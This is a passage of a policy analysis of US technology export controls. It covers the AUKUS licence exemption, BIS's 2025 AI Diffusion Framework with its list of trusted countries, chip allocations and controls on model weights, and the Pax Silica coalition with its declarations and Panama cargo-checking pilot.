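Suppose a firm in Ohio writes flight-control software that lets a group of drones avoid each other and coordinate their targets. A drone maker in Brisbane wants to buy it, with help from the Ohio engineers to install it. Swarming software like this is on the Munitions List, and under the State Department's first draft of the excluded list some of it would have stayed under licence as missile technology. The department relaxed that entry for certain drone flight controls in August 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024). If the value is below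 the limit, the sale now goes like this:

| | Before September 2024 | Under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A State Department licence for the software and an approved agreement covering the engineers' advice | None |
| Check on the buyer | Officials review it with each application | Governments vet it when it enrols; the Ohio firm confirms that it is still on the list |
| Passing the software to a British drone firm | Needs US approval | Free, if the British firm is an authorised user |
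| Passing it to a firm in Singapore | Needs US approval | Needs US approval |

Licence-free exchange is available only if everyone in the deal is on the list. If the Brisbane firm hires an unlisted contractor in Adelaide to test the software, it needs some other authorisation to share it, even though the contractor is Australian and the software never leaves the country. Even when everyone is listed, the Ohio firm would still need a licence to sell the Brisbane firm the guidance software for a long-range missile.

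### The exemption in practice

By the end of 2025 more than 700 British and Australian entities had become authorised users. The State Department checked three months of licence requests for the two countries against the excluded list and found that the list would have barred about 18 per cent of them from the exemption. The department had fast-tracked those requests and decided them in 16.6 days on average, compared with legal limits of 30 days for projects under government agreements and 45 days for others.

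The 18 per cent figure is difficult to interpret because it counts requests regardless of value, and a sensitive Pillar II project is more likely to involve items on the list than a routine sale of spare parts. It also doesn't measure how many licences the exemption avoided, because companies that used it had no reason to apply. The State Department forecast in 2024 that the exemption would free "billions of dollars" of trade, and its 2025 rule expected "far fewer" applications, but these are predictions, not counts of trade that has taken place.

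Much of the trade also falls outside the exemption because it goes through Foreign Military Sales. In these sales, the US government itself sells the arms to the foreign government, and ITAR does not apply. A senior State Department official testified in May 2023 that the "vast majority" of US–Australian defence trade was of this kind. In January 2026 the department told the Congressional Research Service that it was not changing the sales process for the two allies, although industry had asked for parallel reforms.

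The most persistent complaint was about the excluded list, which companies called burdensome. They asked the three governments to align their lists, since Australia and Britain each keep their own. The department replied that the lists would never match perfectly, because they are based on different national control lists, and promised annual reviews for the first five years. One commenter objected that the entry on naval design know-how would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS. The department refused to change the entry, saying that continued review was necessary "to protect critical technologies". That caution has some basis, since the Soviet Union went to great trouble in the 1980s to buy machines for making quieter propellers.

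The entry fits poorly with Pillar II's main project. On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced this first "signature project", which is to develop payloads such as sensors and weapons for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with delivery from 2027. The excluded list still covers design know-how for components used only in classified payloads, or in classified techniques for making such vehicles harder to detect. The ministers supported "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow the list, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defense Ministers' Meeting*. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026), the British defence secretary, John Healey, said that AUKUS had for too long "talked too much and delivered too little", though he thought this had changed.

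The US has since loosened some controls, though mostly outside the list. In February 2026 senior Australian and American officials exchanged letters on making the most of existing exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026). In September the State Department removed some uncrewed underwater vehicles of up to 8,000 pounds from the Munitions List, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). A vehicle generally stays on the Munitions List if its navigation goes beyond following waypoints, keeping station and avoiding collisions. The most autonomous vehicles, which matter most to Pillar II, therefore remain under ITAR. The State Department says it will also review its controls on autonomous capabilities.

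Congress would have to act to narrow the excluded list much further, because the law itself keeps some missile technology out of licence exemptions. A House committee voted 26 to 24 for a bill that would let the government exempt rockets and drones able to carry more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, provided there was a binding agreement with the recipient country. Supporters argue that Pillar II includes hypersonic missiles, which the partners can hardly develop together if every exchange about them needs a licence. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, has urged Congress to shorten the list for AUKUS and for any agreements that follow it. The Arms Control Association's *House Committee Strengthens AUKUS, Weakens Arms Oversight* objects that the bill weakens oversight. The concern is that members of Congress, who already get no notice of exempt transfers, would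 also lose sight of exports of large missiles.

### Japan and the other candidates

In April 2024 the three defence ministers said they were considering cooperation with Japan on Pillar II projects. That September the three countries' leaders said they were also talking to Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. The ministers said they would weigh a country's technological innovation, financing and industrial strengths, its ability to protect sensitive information, and its effect on peace in the Indo-Pacific. These criteria are looser than the comparability test, and nobody has to certify that a country meets them. The ministers' joint statement of May 2026 named no new partner.

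A country that joined an AUKUS project would not gain licence-free trade by doing so. Congress wrote the 2023 exemption only for Australia and Britain, and when commenters asked the State Department to include Canada, it replied that the law did not provide for this. A new country would need either a new act of Congress or the older general route, which requires a binding agreement and a comparability test. It could still use narrower shortcuts. For example, transfers under a government-to-government agreement on joint arms development can already go to any country without a licence, and Japanese participants can benefit from broad authorisations that cover a whole commercial project.

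Japan has the strongest case for joining in terms of technology and money, and Kurt Campbell, then the US deputy secretary of state, publicly supported including it. The main doubt is whether Japan can protect secrets. In 2023 the Washington Post reported that Chinese military hackers had penetrated Japan's classified defence networks in 2020. Japan also lacked a broad system of security clearances for people in private companies, where much of the work on AI and other dual-use technology takes place. A law that took effect in May 2025 extends clearances to sensitive economic information. Some Australian and British officials also objected that the three members should first make their own exchange work.

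South Korea has a large arms industry and some of the world's best shipyards. Its defence minister said in May 2024 that Seoul had discussed joining Pillar II. Its record of protecting secrets is mixed. Police investigated a leak of South Korean submarine designs to Taiwan, and in early 2025 the US Energy Department put the country on its list of "sensitive" countries, which adds checks on cooperation with American national laboratories. South Korea's armed forces also have to give priority to the threat from North Korea, and its governments have differed on how openly to side with Washington against China.

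Canada and New Zealand already share intelligence with the three members through the Five Eyes network, so protecting secrets is less of a concern if they join, though in 2023 a Canadian court convicted a senior police intelligence official of leaking secrets. The objections to Canada were mostly its low defence spending, which its government has since promised to raise, and doubts about what it would contribute beyond the trade it already has under its own exemption. New Zealand's obstacles are largely political. Its 1987 nuclear-free law bars nuclear-powered submarines from its waters. The law does not stop the country from joining Pillar II, but it makes the AUKUS name hard to sell to voters. Helen Clark, a former prime minister, has argued that joining would draw the country into an alliance aimed at China, its largest trading partner.

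Other governments may get some of the benefit of licence-free exchange without joining AUKUS. According to ExecutiveGov's *ITAR Sprint Advances General License, Faster Reviews*, the State Department finished a 90-day overhaul of ITAR in October 2026 that includes a new general licence. Under this licence, the department would clear shipments of specified items in advance for a small group of "highly trusted" foreign governments. The article does not name the governments or describe how the department will choose them.

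## The AI Diffusion Framework of 2025: a published list of trusted countries

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published a list of trusted countries and the criteria they had to meet. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gave companies in 18 foreign countries almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and rationed the chips for most other countries. BIS never enforced the rule, but it remains the clearest official definition of a trusted country for AI.

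Since late 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with a parent in China or another D:5 country. They did not need one for other buyers in Poland or Malaysia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded after the rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of it served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the RAND research organisation, added that BIS had few means of checking data centres when it did not know where they or the chips were. BIS responded by requiring a licence for these chips everywhere and then exempting the buyers that worried it least. The rule would have shown officials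 where large numbers of chips were going.

### The criteria and the three groups

BIS gave two criteria for the exempt countries. It wrote that the government of each "has implemented measures to prevent diversion of advanced technologies" and that each had "an ecosystem that will enable and encourage firms" to use advanced models for the common security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies and partners. Besides the United States, the list named 18 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

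At the other extreme were the D:5 countries and Macau, for which BIS kept its existing policy of refusing almost every application. Every other country fell into a middle group, whose buyers had three ways to get chips:

- A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The exporter had to notify BIS and sell directly, without a distributor. BIS counted purchases by the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not get round the limit by ordering through several subsidiaries.
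- For larger orders the exporter needed a licence. BIS would normally grant it until the country reached its allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that BIS would refuse.
- A company that wanted still more could apply to become a validated end user.

A country's allocation was large for the time. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, pointed out on the podcast that clusters of more than 20,000 chips had been rare until recently. BIS meant the middle group to be able to train all but the most advanced models. But the allocation was set in computing power, not chips, so it would have covered fewer chips with each new generation.

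A government could double its country's chip allocation by giving Washington assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS reserved a second list for governments that did so, but the list was still empty in July 2025, according to CustomsMobile's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025). By then, governments had little reason to negotiate because BIS had said it would not enforce the rule.

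### Two orders for the same chips

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule, and a cloud company in Rotterdam and another in Gdańsk had each ordered 5,000 H100s, a total of 80 million TPP per order, from an American exporter in the summer of 2025. The Netherlands was on the list of trusted countries, but Poland was not.

| | Rotterdam | Gdańsk |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | None | Needed, because the order is three times the yearly limit for small orders |
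| Documents | A certificate signed by the buyer | A purchase order and a calculation of the total TPP, with the licence application |
| Who decides | The exporter, by checking that the buyer qualifies | BIS, which presumes approval while Poland has allocation left |
| Effect on other buyers | None | Uses about a tenth of Poland's allocation to the end of 2027 |
| Selling the chips on to a firm in Estonia | Needs BIS's authorisation | Needs BIS's authorisation |

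Buyers in Poland could place nine such orders before the tenth went over the limit. Orders would count toward the limit whether they came from Polish firms or from, for instance, Amazon building a data centre near Warsaw under an ordinary licence.

The Dutch company signs one certificate for all later shipments. It promises not to pass the chips to users or uses that the EAR prohibit, not to transfer them without BIS's permission to any company located or headquartered outside the listed countries, and not to rent them to such companies for training the largest closed models. The exporter has to send BIS the certificate only when the buyer's total reaches 253 million TPP, or about 15,800 H100s, so BIS would not have had smaller buyers' certificates on file. The exemption did not provide for any inspection after delivery.

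The exemption depended on the buyer's ownership as well as its location. If the Rotterdam company had a parent in Poland, it could not use the exemption, and if the parent was in China, BIS would presumptively deny a license. The exporter therefore had to find out who ultimately owned the buyer, which can be difficult when the owners use holding companies.

### How a company could earn trust

The new rule split the existing validated end-user status for data centres in two. Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed country. A single approval let such a company build data centres anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, if it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. National status was open to companies from the middle group, but each approval covered only one country. Heim gives the example of G42, which would have needed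 separate approvals for the UAE and Kenya, while Microsoft would have needed only one for all the permitted countries.

A company with universal status could put no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power outside the listed countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. One with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore put up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, including up to 70,000 in India, which is more than India's whole ordinary allocation.

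National status capped each company's computing power in each country at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion (about 316,000) in 2027. BIS set these caps to keep the holder about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. Chips held under this status did not count against the country's allocation, so by 2027 one approved Indian company could have held six times as much computing power in India as all the ordinary licence applicants there together. BIS was evidently more willing to trust a company it had examined than a country it had not listed. The company's status still depended on its government, because BIS expected an arrangement between that government and Washington, and the company could lose its status if either side ended it.

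The security conditions were in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR, and they are among the most detailed published requirements for a trusted data centre. Some concerned the company and its connections:

- The company, its parent and its subsidiaries had to be free of ties to the military or military intelligence of D:5 countries, including joint research.
- It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, or on equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, such as Huawei's.
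- It had to report investors from D:5 countries, apart from very small holdings in some listed companies.
- It could not let former employees of a D:5 government, army or intelligence service enter the data centre unescorted. People who had worked for private companies from those countries needed extra vetting.

The operator also had to meet the security standard that US agencies require of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes. The operator had to detect tampering with the chips, keep a chain of custody while they were in transit, and report theft to BIS within 30 days. Twice a year it had to account for every advanced chip it owned. BIS could inspect its records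 and facilities and could withdraw the status if the operator broke the conditions.

BIS also forbade using the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other repression, and asked applicants for a credible plan to respect human rights. A company in a listed country that bought chips for use at home had to meet none of these conditions. BIS relied on its trust in the company's government instead, so the Rotterdam company could keep 5,000 H100s in a building with windows and employ unvetted night staff there. BIS had written that some risk of theft remained even in allied countries.

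### The control on model weights

The same rule contained the first US export control on AI model weights. BIS added entry 4E091 to its control list to cover closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Heim estimated that the computing for a training run that size costs more than $100 million. BIS used computation as a proxy for capability because, for a given design, more computation generally makes a model more capable. It chose 10²⁶ because developers already stored weaker models around the world, and because government experts expected models above that threshold to make weapons development and cyberattacks significantly easier.

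An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would refuse by default unless the recipient was based in a listed country. Companies from listed countries were exempt, and could also store the weights in middle-group countries if the facility met the main security conditions for validated end users. Those included keeping the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave through each connection, so that an intruder could not copy the weights out in a few months.

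BIS also claimed jurisdiction over foreign models. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed American permission to send the weights abroad, because the chips were subject to the EAR. If the American subsidiary of a company from an unlisted country hired a cloud company in the United States to train a controlled model, BIS wanted the cloud company to ask whether the customer planned to send the weights abroad.

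BIS exempted published model weights from the control because it thought publishing them did more good than harm for the time being. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, reasoning that thieves would have no need to steal them. The control would therefore have loosened automatically whenever a developer anywhere, including in China, published a model more capable than the previous best published one.

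### Testing the list against its criteria

The list is hard to reconcile with BIS's own criteria. Column A:5 of the Country Groups then included 37 countries, and about 20 of them were missing from the AI list, among them Austria, the Czech Republic, Greece, India, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Taiwan was on the AI list but not in A:5. BIS therefore considered Poland's government reliable enough for some of its most generous licence exceptions on sensitive technology, but not for unlimited AI chips.

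BIS left 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32 off the list. It may have had good reasons, but in the published rule it did not give them for any particular country, and it did not discuss India, Israel, Singapore or Switzerland.

The exclusions within the EU are the hardest to defend on the diversion criterion. All member states apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports. Enforcement is national and probably varies, but BIS offered no evidence that Portugal's was worse than Spain's. The case for excluding Singapore is stronger, because it is a large trading hub for goods going to the rest of Asia. In November 2026 a different administration put Singapore on its short list of countries with a high risk of diversion.

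The ecosystem criterion is vaguer. Neutrality cannot explain why Switzerland failed it, since Ireland is neutral and passed. India has a large software industry and cooperates with Washington on defence, but it also buys Russian arms, which could raise doubts about whether it shares American interests. Israel has a strong AI industry and close military ties to the United States, and Nvidia employs thousands of engineers there. Its omission is hard to reconcile with either half of the criterion, unless officials had in mind its past transfers of military technology to China, which led to disputes with Washington around 2000.

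BIS also worded the criterion in two ways. In the part of the rule on chips, the ecosystem had to serve common security interests, while in the part on weights it needed only to encourage uses with "significant economic benefits". These tests are different enough that it would be surprising if the same 18 countries passed both. Officials probably agreed on the countries first and described them afterwards. Heim summed up the group as mostly NATO allies, the Five Eyes and Ireland, which describes existing alliances more than anything specific to AI.

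The rule had no procedure for a country to apply for the list, and BIS did not say what would lead it to remove a country. A company could learn from supplement no. 10 how to become a validated end user, but the Polish government had no similar guidance for joining the list. The most it could seek under the rule was a doubled allocation.

### Objections from governments and industry

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and the trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states, and argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The certificate conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely. A German company that had signed it could not sell its chips to an Austrian one without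 permission from Washington.

American companies objected more loudly. Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that the administration had drafted it in secret. Oracle, which sells cloud services on Nvidia chips, said the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a narrower complaint. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but wanted the country limits removed because, he said, countries such as Poland, India and Israel could not count on getting enough chips and would look to China instead. If he was right, the limits would work against the purpose of the list, since a country's "ecosystem" depends partly on whose chips it can buy.

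Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* notes that not every AI company opposed the rule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported it and argued for a lower limit on small orders, because smugglers could use orders just below 1,700 chips to avoid review.

The experts on the podcast disagreed about how much the rule would have cost. Patel expected Nvidia to lose sales, because Western data centres lacked space for all the chips that other countries could no longer buy. Large American cloud companies stood to gain, since one approval would let them build almost anywhere while local rivals struggled with the paperwork. Jordan Schneider, the host, said Brunei, for example, would probably have to rent from Amazon instead of building its own AI data centre. That outcome may have suited BIS, whose stated aims included keeping American companies in the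 lead, but it lends some support to the complaint that the list protected American business as well as security.

The protests are imperfect evidence of harm. Goodrich recalled that companies had predicted catastrophe from earlier controls and then told their shareholders to expect no effect. Heim suspected that some firms were protesting more loudly than usual because the incoming administration might drop the rule. Heim also thought exporters might need fewer licences in total, since under the previous rules Microsoft had to apply for each shipment to the UAE.

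### How the rule ended

On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. According to Mondaq, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries around the world". Kessler did not name these countries or set out criteria, so the administration still used the word "trusted" but no longer defined it.

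Some critics had accepted the need for a rule. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* agreed that the list wrongly left out friendly countries such as Iceland and Israel, but compared scrapping the rule to throwing out a faulty toaster before buying a new one. Removing the control on model weights also removed the check on training runs in rented data centres, which apparently reopened the gap for remote access.

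Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the announcement was not a final rescission, and the country list stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the GAO to review the matter in November 2025. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, the GAO decided that the instruction not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send such rules to Congress, and BIS had not done so.

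Exporters had to guess which older requirements still applied, because the unenforced text had rewritten some of them. BIS did not confirm until 31 May 2026 that companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau still needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

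In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a similar rule, which would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world. Officials would have considered agreements between governments and the amount of computing power each user wanted. After Bloomberg reported the draft, the department said it would not return to the "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" framework of its predecessors, and in March it withdrew the draft (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*).

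BIS formally rescinded the framework on 19 November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that names countries with a high risk of diversion instead of trusted ones. The rule removed the list of 18 countries, the allocations, the buyer's certificate and the allowance for small orders. It also removed both kinds of validated data centre, their security conditions, and the entry for model weights, including its coverage of models trained abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the two parts that survived are an exception for private companies that develop, make or store advanced chips for lawful customers, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

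## Pax Silica: membership of a US-led AI coalition

Seven months after the Trump administration announced the end of the list of 18 trusted countries, the State Department began to assemble its own group. Pax Silica, roughly "the peace of silicon", is a coalition that covers everything AI depends on, from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in Washington on 12 December 2025. Governments join by signing a short declaration, which does not change the export rules. BIS improved the standing of the United Arab Emirates through a separate rule in July 2026, six months after the country signed.

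### What a government signs

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has fewer than 600 words, most of them about industry. Its signatories encourage partnerships in AI models, networks, semiconductors, minerals processing and energy, among other fields, and want to reduce "excessive dependencies". They also object to overcapacity and dumping, evidently with China in mind.

On security, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, to protect both from "undue access, influence, or control". Each government therefore continues to enforce its own rules, with no common list of goods and no joint inspectors. CoCom also had no treaty, but its members agreed on which machine tools to keep from the Soviet bloc.

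The signatories also want to build "trusted information networks", which cover communications systems, fibre-optic cables and data centres. The EU's governments had listed what makes a network supplier risky, but the Pax Silica signatories did not define "trusted", so a member that runs its mobile network on Huawei equipment breaks no promise. The nearest thing to a benefit of membership is an undertaking to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, but it is unclear whether every signatory counts as a trusted partner.

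The declaration is not a treaty. Ng (2025), in *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*, described it as non-binding when Singapore signed. The European Commission later confirmed that it was a political statement without legal force, according to a Euronews report cited by Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. The text does not provide for a secretariat, a dispute procedure or a way to suspend members. A government can therefore join quickly and with little commitment, but its partners have no formal way to enforce the commitments it makes.

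### Who has joined

The declaration contains no test for admission. The State Department describes the coalition as one of "allied and trusted partners" organised around shared strategic assets such as computing power, silicon, critical minerals and energy, according to MeriTalk. In a funding notice from the summer of 2026, the department referred to countries it had "targeted" as potential partners and listed Indonesia, Taiwan, Türkiye and Vietnam alongside existing members. It seems that American officials decide which countries to approach, and that a country need not meet any published condition first.

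| When | Who signed |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States |
| January and February 2026 | Qatar (12 January), the United Arab Emirates, India (February) |
| By June 2026 | Finland, Norway, the Philippines, Sweden |
| 25–26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama |

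Accounts of the first signing differ on Israel's role. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* reports that Israel attended without signing. *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) both list Israel as a signatory, and the Australian and Japanese governments attended. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, as KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported. Taiwan, the EU and Canada were observers. All of these have since joined except Canada, which was not among the signatories in June. Taiwan did not sign the declaration but endorsed its principles in a joint statement with Washington.

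The June summit brought membership to 24, according to Asianet Newsable's *US to launch AI supply chain credentialing pilot in Panama* (2026), which names all the members. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a Washington technology think tank's timeline, counted 25 by August without naming the newcomer. Official figures are no more precise, and the State Department's own funding notice that summer still referred to 16 partners. The figure of 35 that is sometimes cited comes from a separate statement on AI Opportunity, which commits its signatories to even less. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) also gives 35 as the number of countries and regions that attended the June meeting.

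The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU on 25 June. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), it argued that working with allies would contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty". Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden have also signed individually. France has not, so it belongs only through its EU membership. Tao, citing Euronews, reports that French critics saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

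### What the members have in common

Most members have something the AI industry needs. Australia, Chile and Kazakhstan have minerals. South Korea makes memory chips, Japan supplies chemicals and optics, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have large state investment funds, and Panama has its canal. This does not explain every choice. Christopher Cytera, a semiconductor executive writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, observed that Israel and Singapore are leaders in AI but control no chokepoint in it.

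Cytera wrote before the June summit, when Germany and the Netherlands had not yet joined, and concluded that Washington was choosing partners more for their political alignment than for their industrial weight. The June signings weaken that argument. Political alignment is also a poor explanation for some members, since India buys Russian arms and Kazakhstan belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance.

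Only nine of the 18 countries on the Biden administration's 2025 list of trusted countries were among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica in June 2026. Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand and Spain had not signed in their own right, and Taiwan had only endorsed the principles. Thirteen countries that BIS had put in its rationed middle group, including India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were now partners.

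The two groups differ partly because they involve different risks. A place on the 2025 list would have let companies buy chips without a licence, so a mistake about a country could have put thousands of chips in the wrong hands. Signing a Pax Silica declaration gives a country no chips, so Washington can admit members more freely. For example, BIS named Singapore as a country with a high risk of diversion within a day of Singapore signing a second Pax Silica declaration in November 2026.

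Membership can still provoke opposition at home. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned technology hub that would cover about 3,000 football fields, according to Maxwell (2026) in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The second text is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which the seven founders signed with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates on 15 November 2026. Tulsa Today printed it in full. The American drafters use "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI since an executive order in September. According to a footnote, this means "artificial intelligence" for some participants.

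Fourteen of the 24 known members did not sign, including the EU and the five EU countries that had joined separately. The Netherlands, probably the most important member for chipmaking equipment, was absent. So were the Philippines and Panama, although Panama is the site of the coalition's first project. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* describes the gathering as a meeting of the initiative's founders, which may explain some of these absences. The State Department has not published a reason for each absence.

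The main advance on the first declaration is a pair of definitions. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains and meet either of two tests:

- Their theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by "hostile actors" would give a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the participants.
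- Their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security.

Critical infrastructure means the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and on which the participants' security, economies and essential services depend. These include ports, transport, communications, energy supply and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The definition applies where disruption, hostile control or exposure of the data passing through these systems would cause significant harm.

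An Nvidia H100 clearly satisfies the first definition because it is a good that AI supply chains depend on and that a hostile army could use to train military models. A chip in a games console is harder to place, because the definition has no performance threshold like the TPP limit in US rules, and ten governments could each draw the line differently. The signatories also did not identify the "hostile actors". If China is one, the definition covers chips that China buys lawfully as well as those it smuggles, since "acquisition" does not have to be illegal.

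The weights of an advanced model appear to count as software or knowledge, though the signatories did not mention models by name. A thief who copied them from a developer's servers would be taking a sensitive technology. The definition works less well when a developer publishes the weights, because the transfer is authorised but hostile actors can still acquire the model. BIS's 2025 rule dealt with this problem by exempting published weights. BIS removed its control on weights in the same week as the San Francisco signing, so the United States agreed that such technologies need protecting just as it gave up its own export licence requirement for weights.

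The second definition names ports, but a port qualifies only if AI supply chains run through it and losing it would cause serious harm. The ports at either end of the Panama Canal probably qualify. Until recently a subsidiary of the Hong Kong group CK Hutchison ran two of the canal's ports, and Panama's courts have annulled the concession, according to La Nación's *EE.UU. invertirá en trazabilidad de microchips y Panamá oficiará de plan piloto*. Washington regarded the concession as a form of Chinese control. Another signatory could have regarded the subsidiary as an ordinary commercial operator, and the declaration provides no way to settle such a disagreement.

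The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed groups would deal with:

- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of AI in important sectors;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs;
- the security and resilience of AI.

At the meeting, officials discussed what these groups could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Until the groups produce something, the definitions have no effect on any shipment. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* sensibly suggested judging the effort by whether partners' access to chips, minerals and energy infrastructure changes.

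### Pax Pass: checking cargo in Panama

The coalition's most concrete plan is a system for checking shipments of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, starting in Panama. The U.S. Department of State's call for bids, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), names the system the Silicon Highway, and it is also known as Pax Pass.

Suppose a manufacturer ships a container of AI servers through Panama to a data centre in Brazil. If the system worked as the department hopes, the shipment would pass through these steps:

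1. The shipper's customs filings and cargo manifest would go into the system, with the commercial invoice if the shipper chose to add it. AI software would compare them and flag anomalies, such as an invoice for expensive servers attached to a manifest for office computers.
2. Staff would add X-ray images and detailed photographs. Other AI models would look for goods that did not match their description, or for an unexpected density or quantity.
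3. If the container passed, the shipper could enter a registry of "trusted shippers", whose cargo customs officers would send through a "Fast Lane".
4. A cryptographically signed log would record each step in the container's journey from the freight facility to the destination port.

A check of this kind could have exposed Toshiba Machine's false description of its milling machines. But it is much weaker against diversion, because the signed log ends at the destination port, although the department also hopes to follow goods as far as their "end-use deployment". A signature on the log shows who made an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry was true. A smuggler who got onto the registry would face fewer checks than an honest newcomer. AI chips are light and valuable, so much of the trade in them goes by air and need not pass near the canal.

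The United States would pay for the pilot with up to $50 million of foreign aid, if the money is available. Only American organisations could bid, and the U.S. Department of State would approve every foreign participant. The department told bidders in its *Questions and Answers* (2026) that the $50 million had to cover both Panama and later countries, which it would choose after the pilot. Other funders would then have to keep the system running.

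One bidder asked what would happen if the platform's operator also had a shipping business, giving it an interest in which cargo got fast treatment. Officials answered that applicants had to disclose such conflicts and that officials would set any safeguards in the terms of the award. *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026), from Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal spending, found no complete public framework for human review, correcting mistakes or appeals. Customs authorities would keep their legal powers, but a wrong score could still delay a lawful shipment.

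There is little public sign of the system yet. Bids closed on 20 August 2026, and the department had planned to begin work on 30 September, but by 17 November Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won an award. A private platform is further along. BigBear.ai, an American company, says that a Panamanian logistics group agreed in May to use its platform, which verifies drivers' identities and container seals. There is no evidence that the company applied for the State Department's money.

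The larger Pax Silica Fund is equally tentative. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### Duties for partners, exceptions for Washington

Cytera complained in the CEPA article that the criteria for joining were unclear and the commitments vague, and wanted a definition of who qualifies and why, clear responsibilities for each partner, and specific joint projects. The State Department has since addressed part of this, with a project in Panama, at least on paper, and an agreement among ten members on what they want to protect. It has still not said what a country must do to qualify or what it must do once it is a member.

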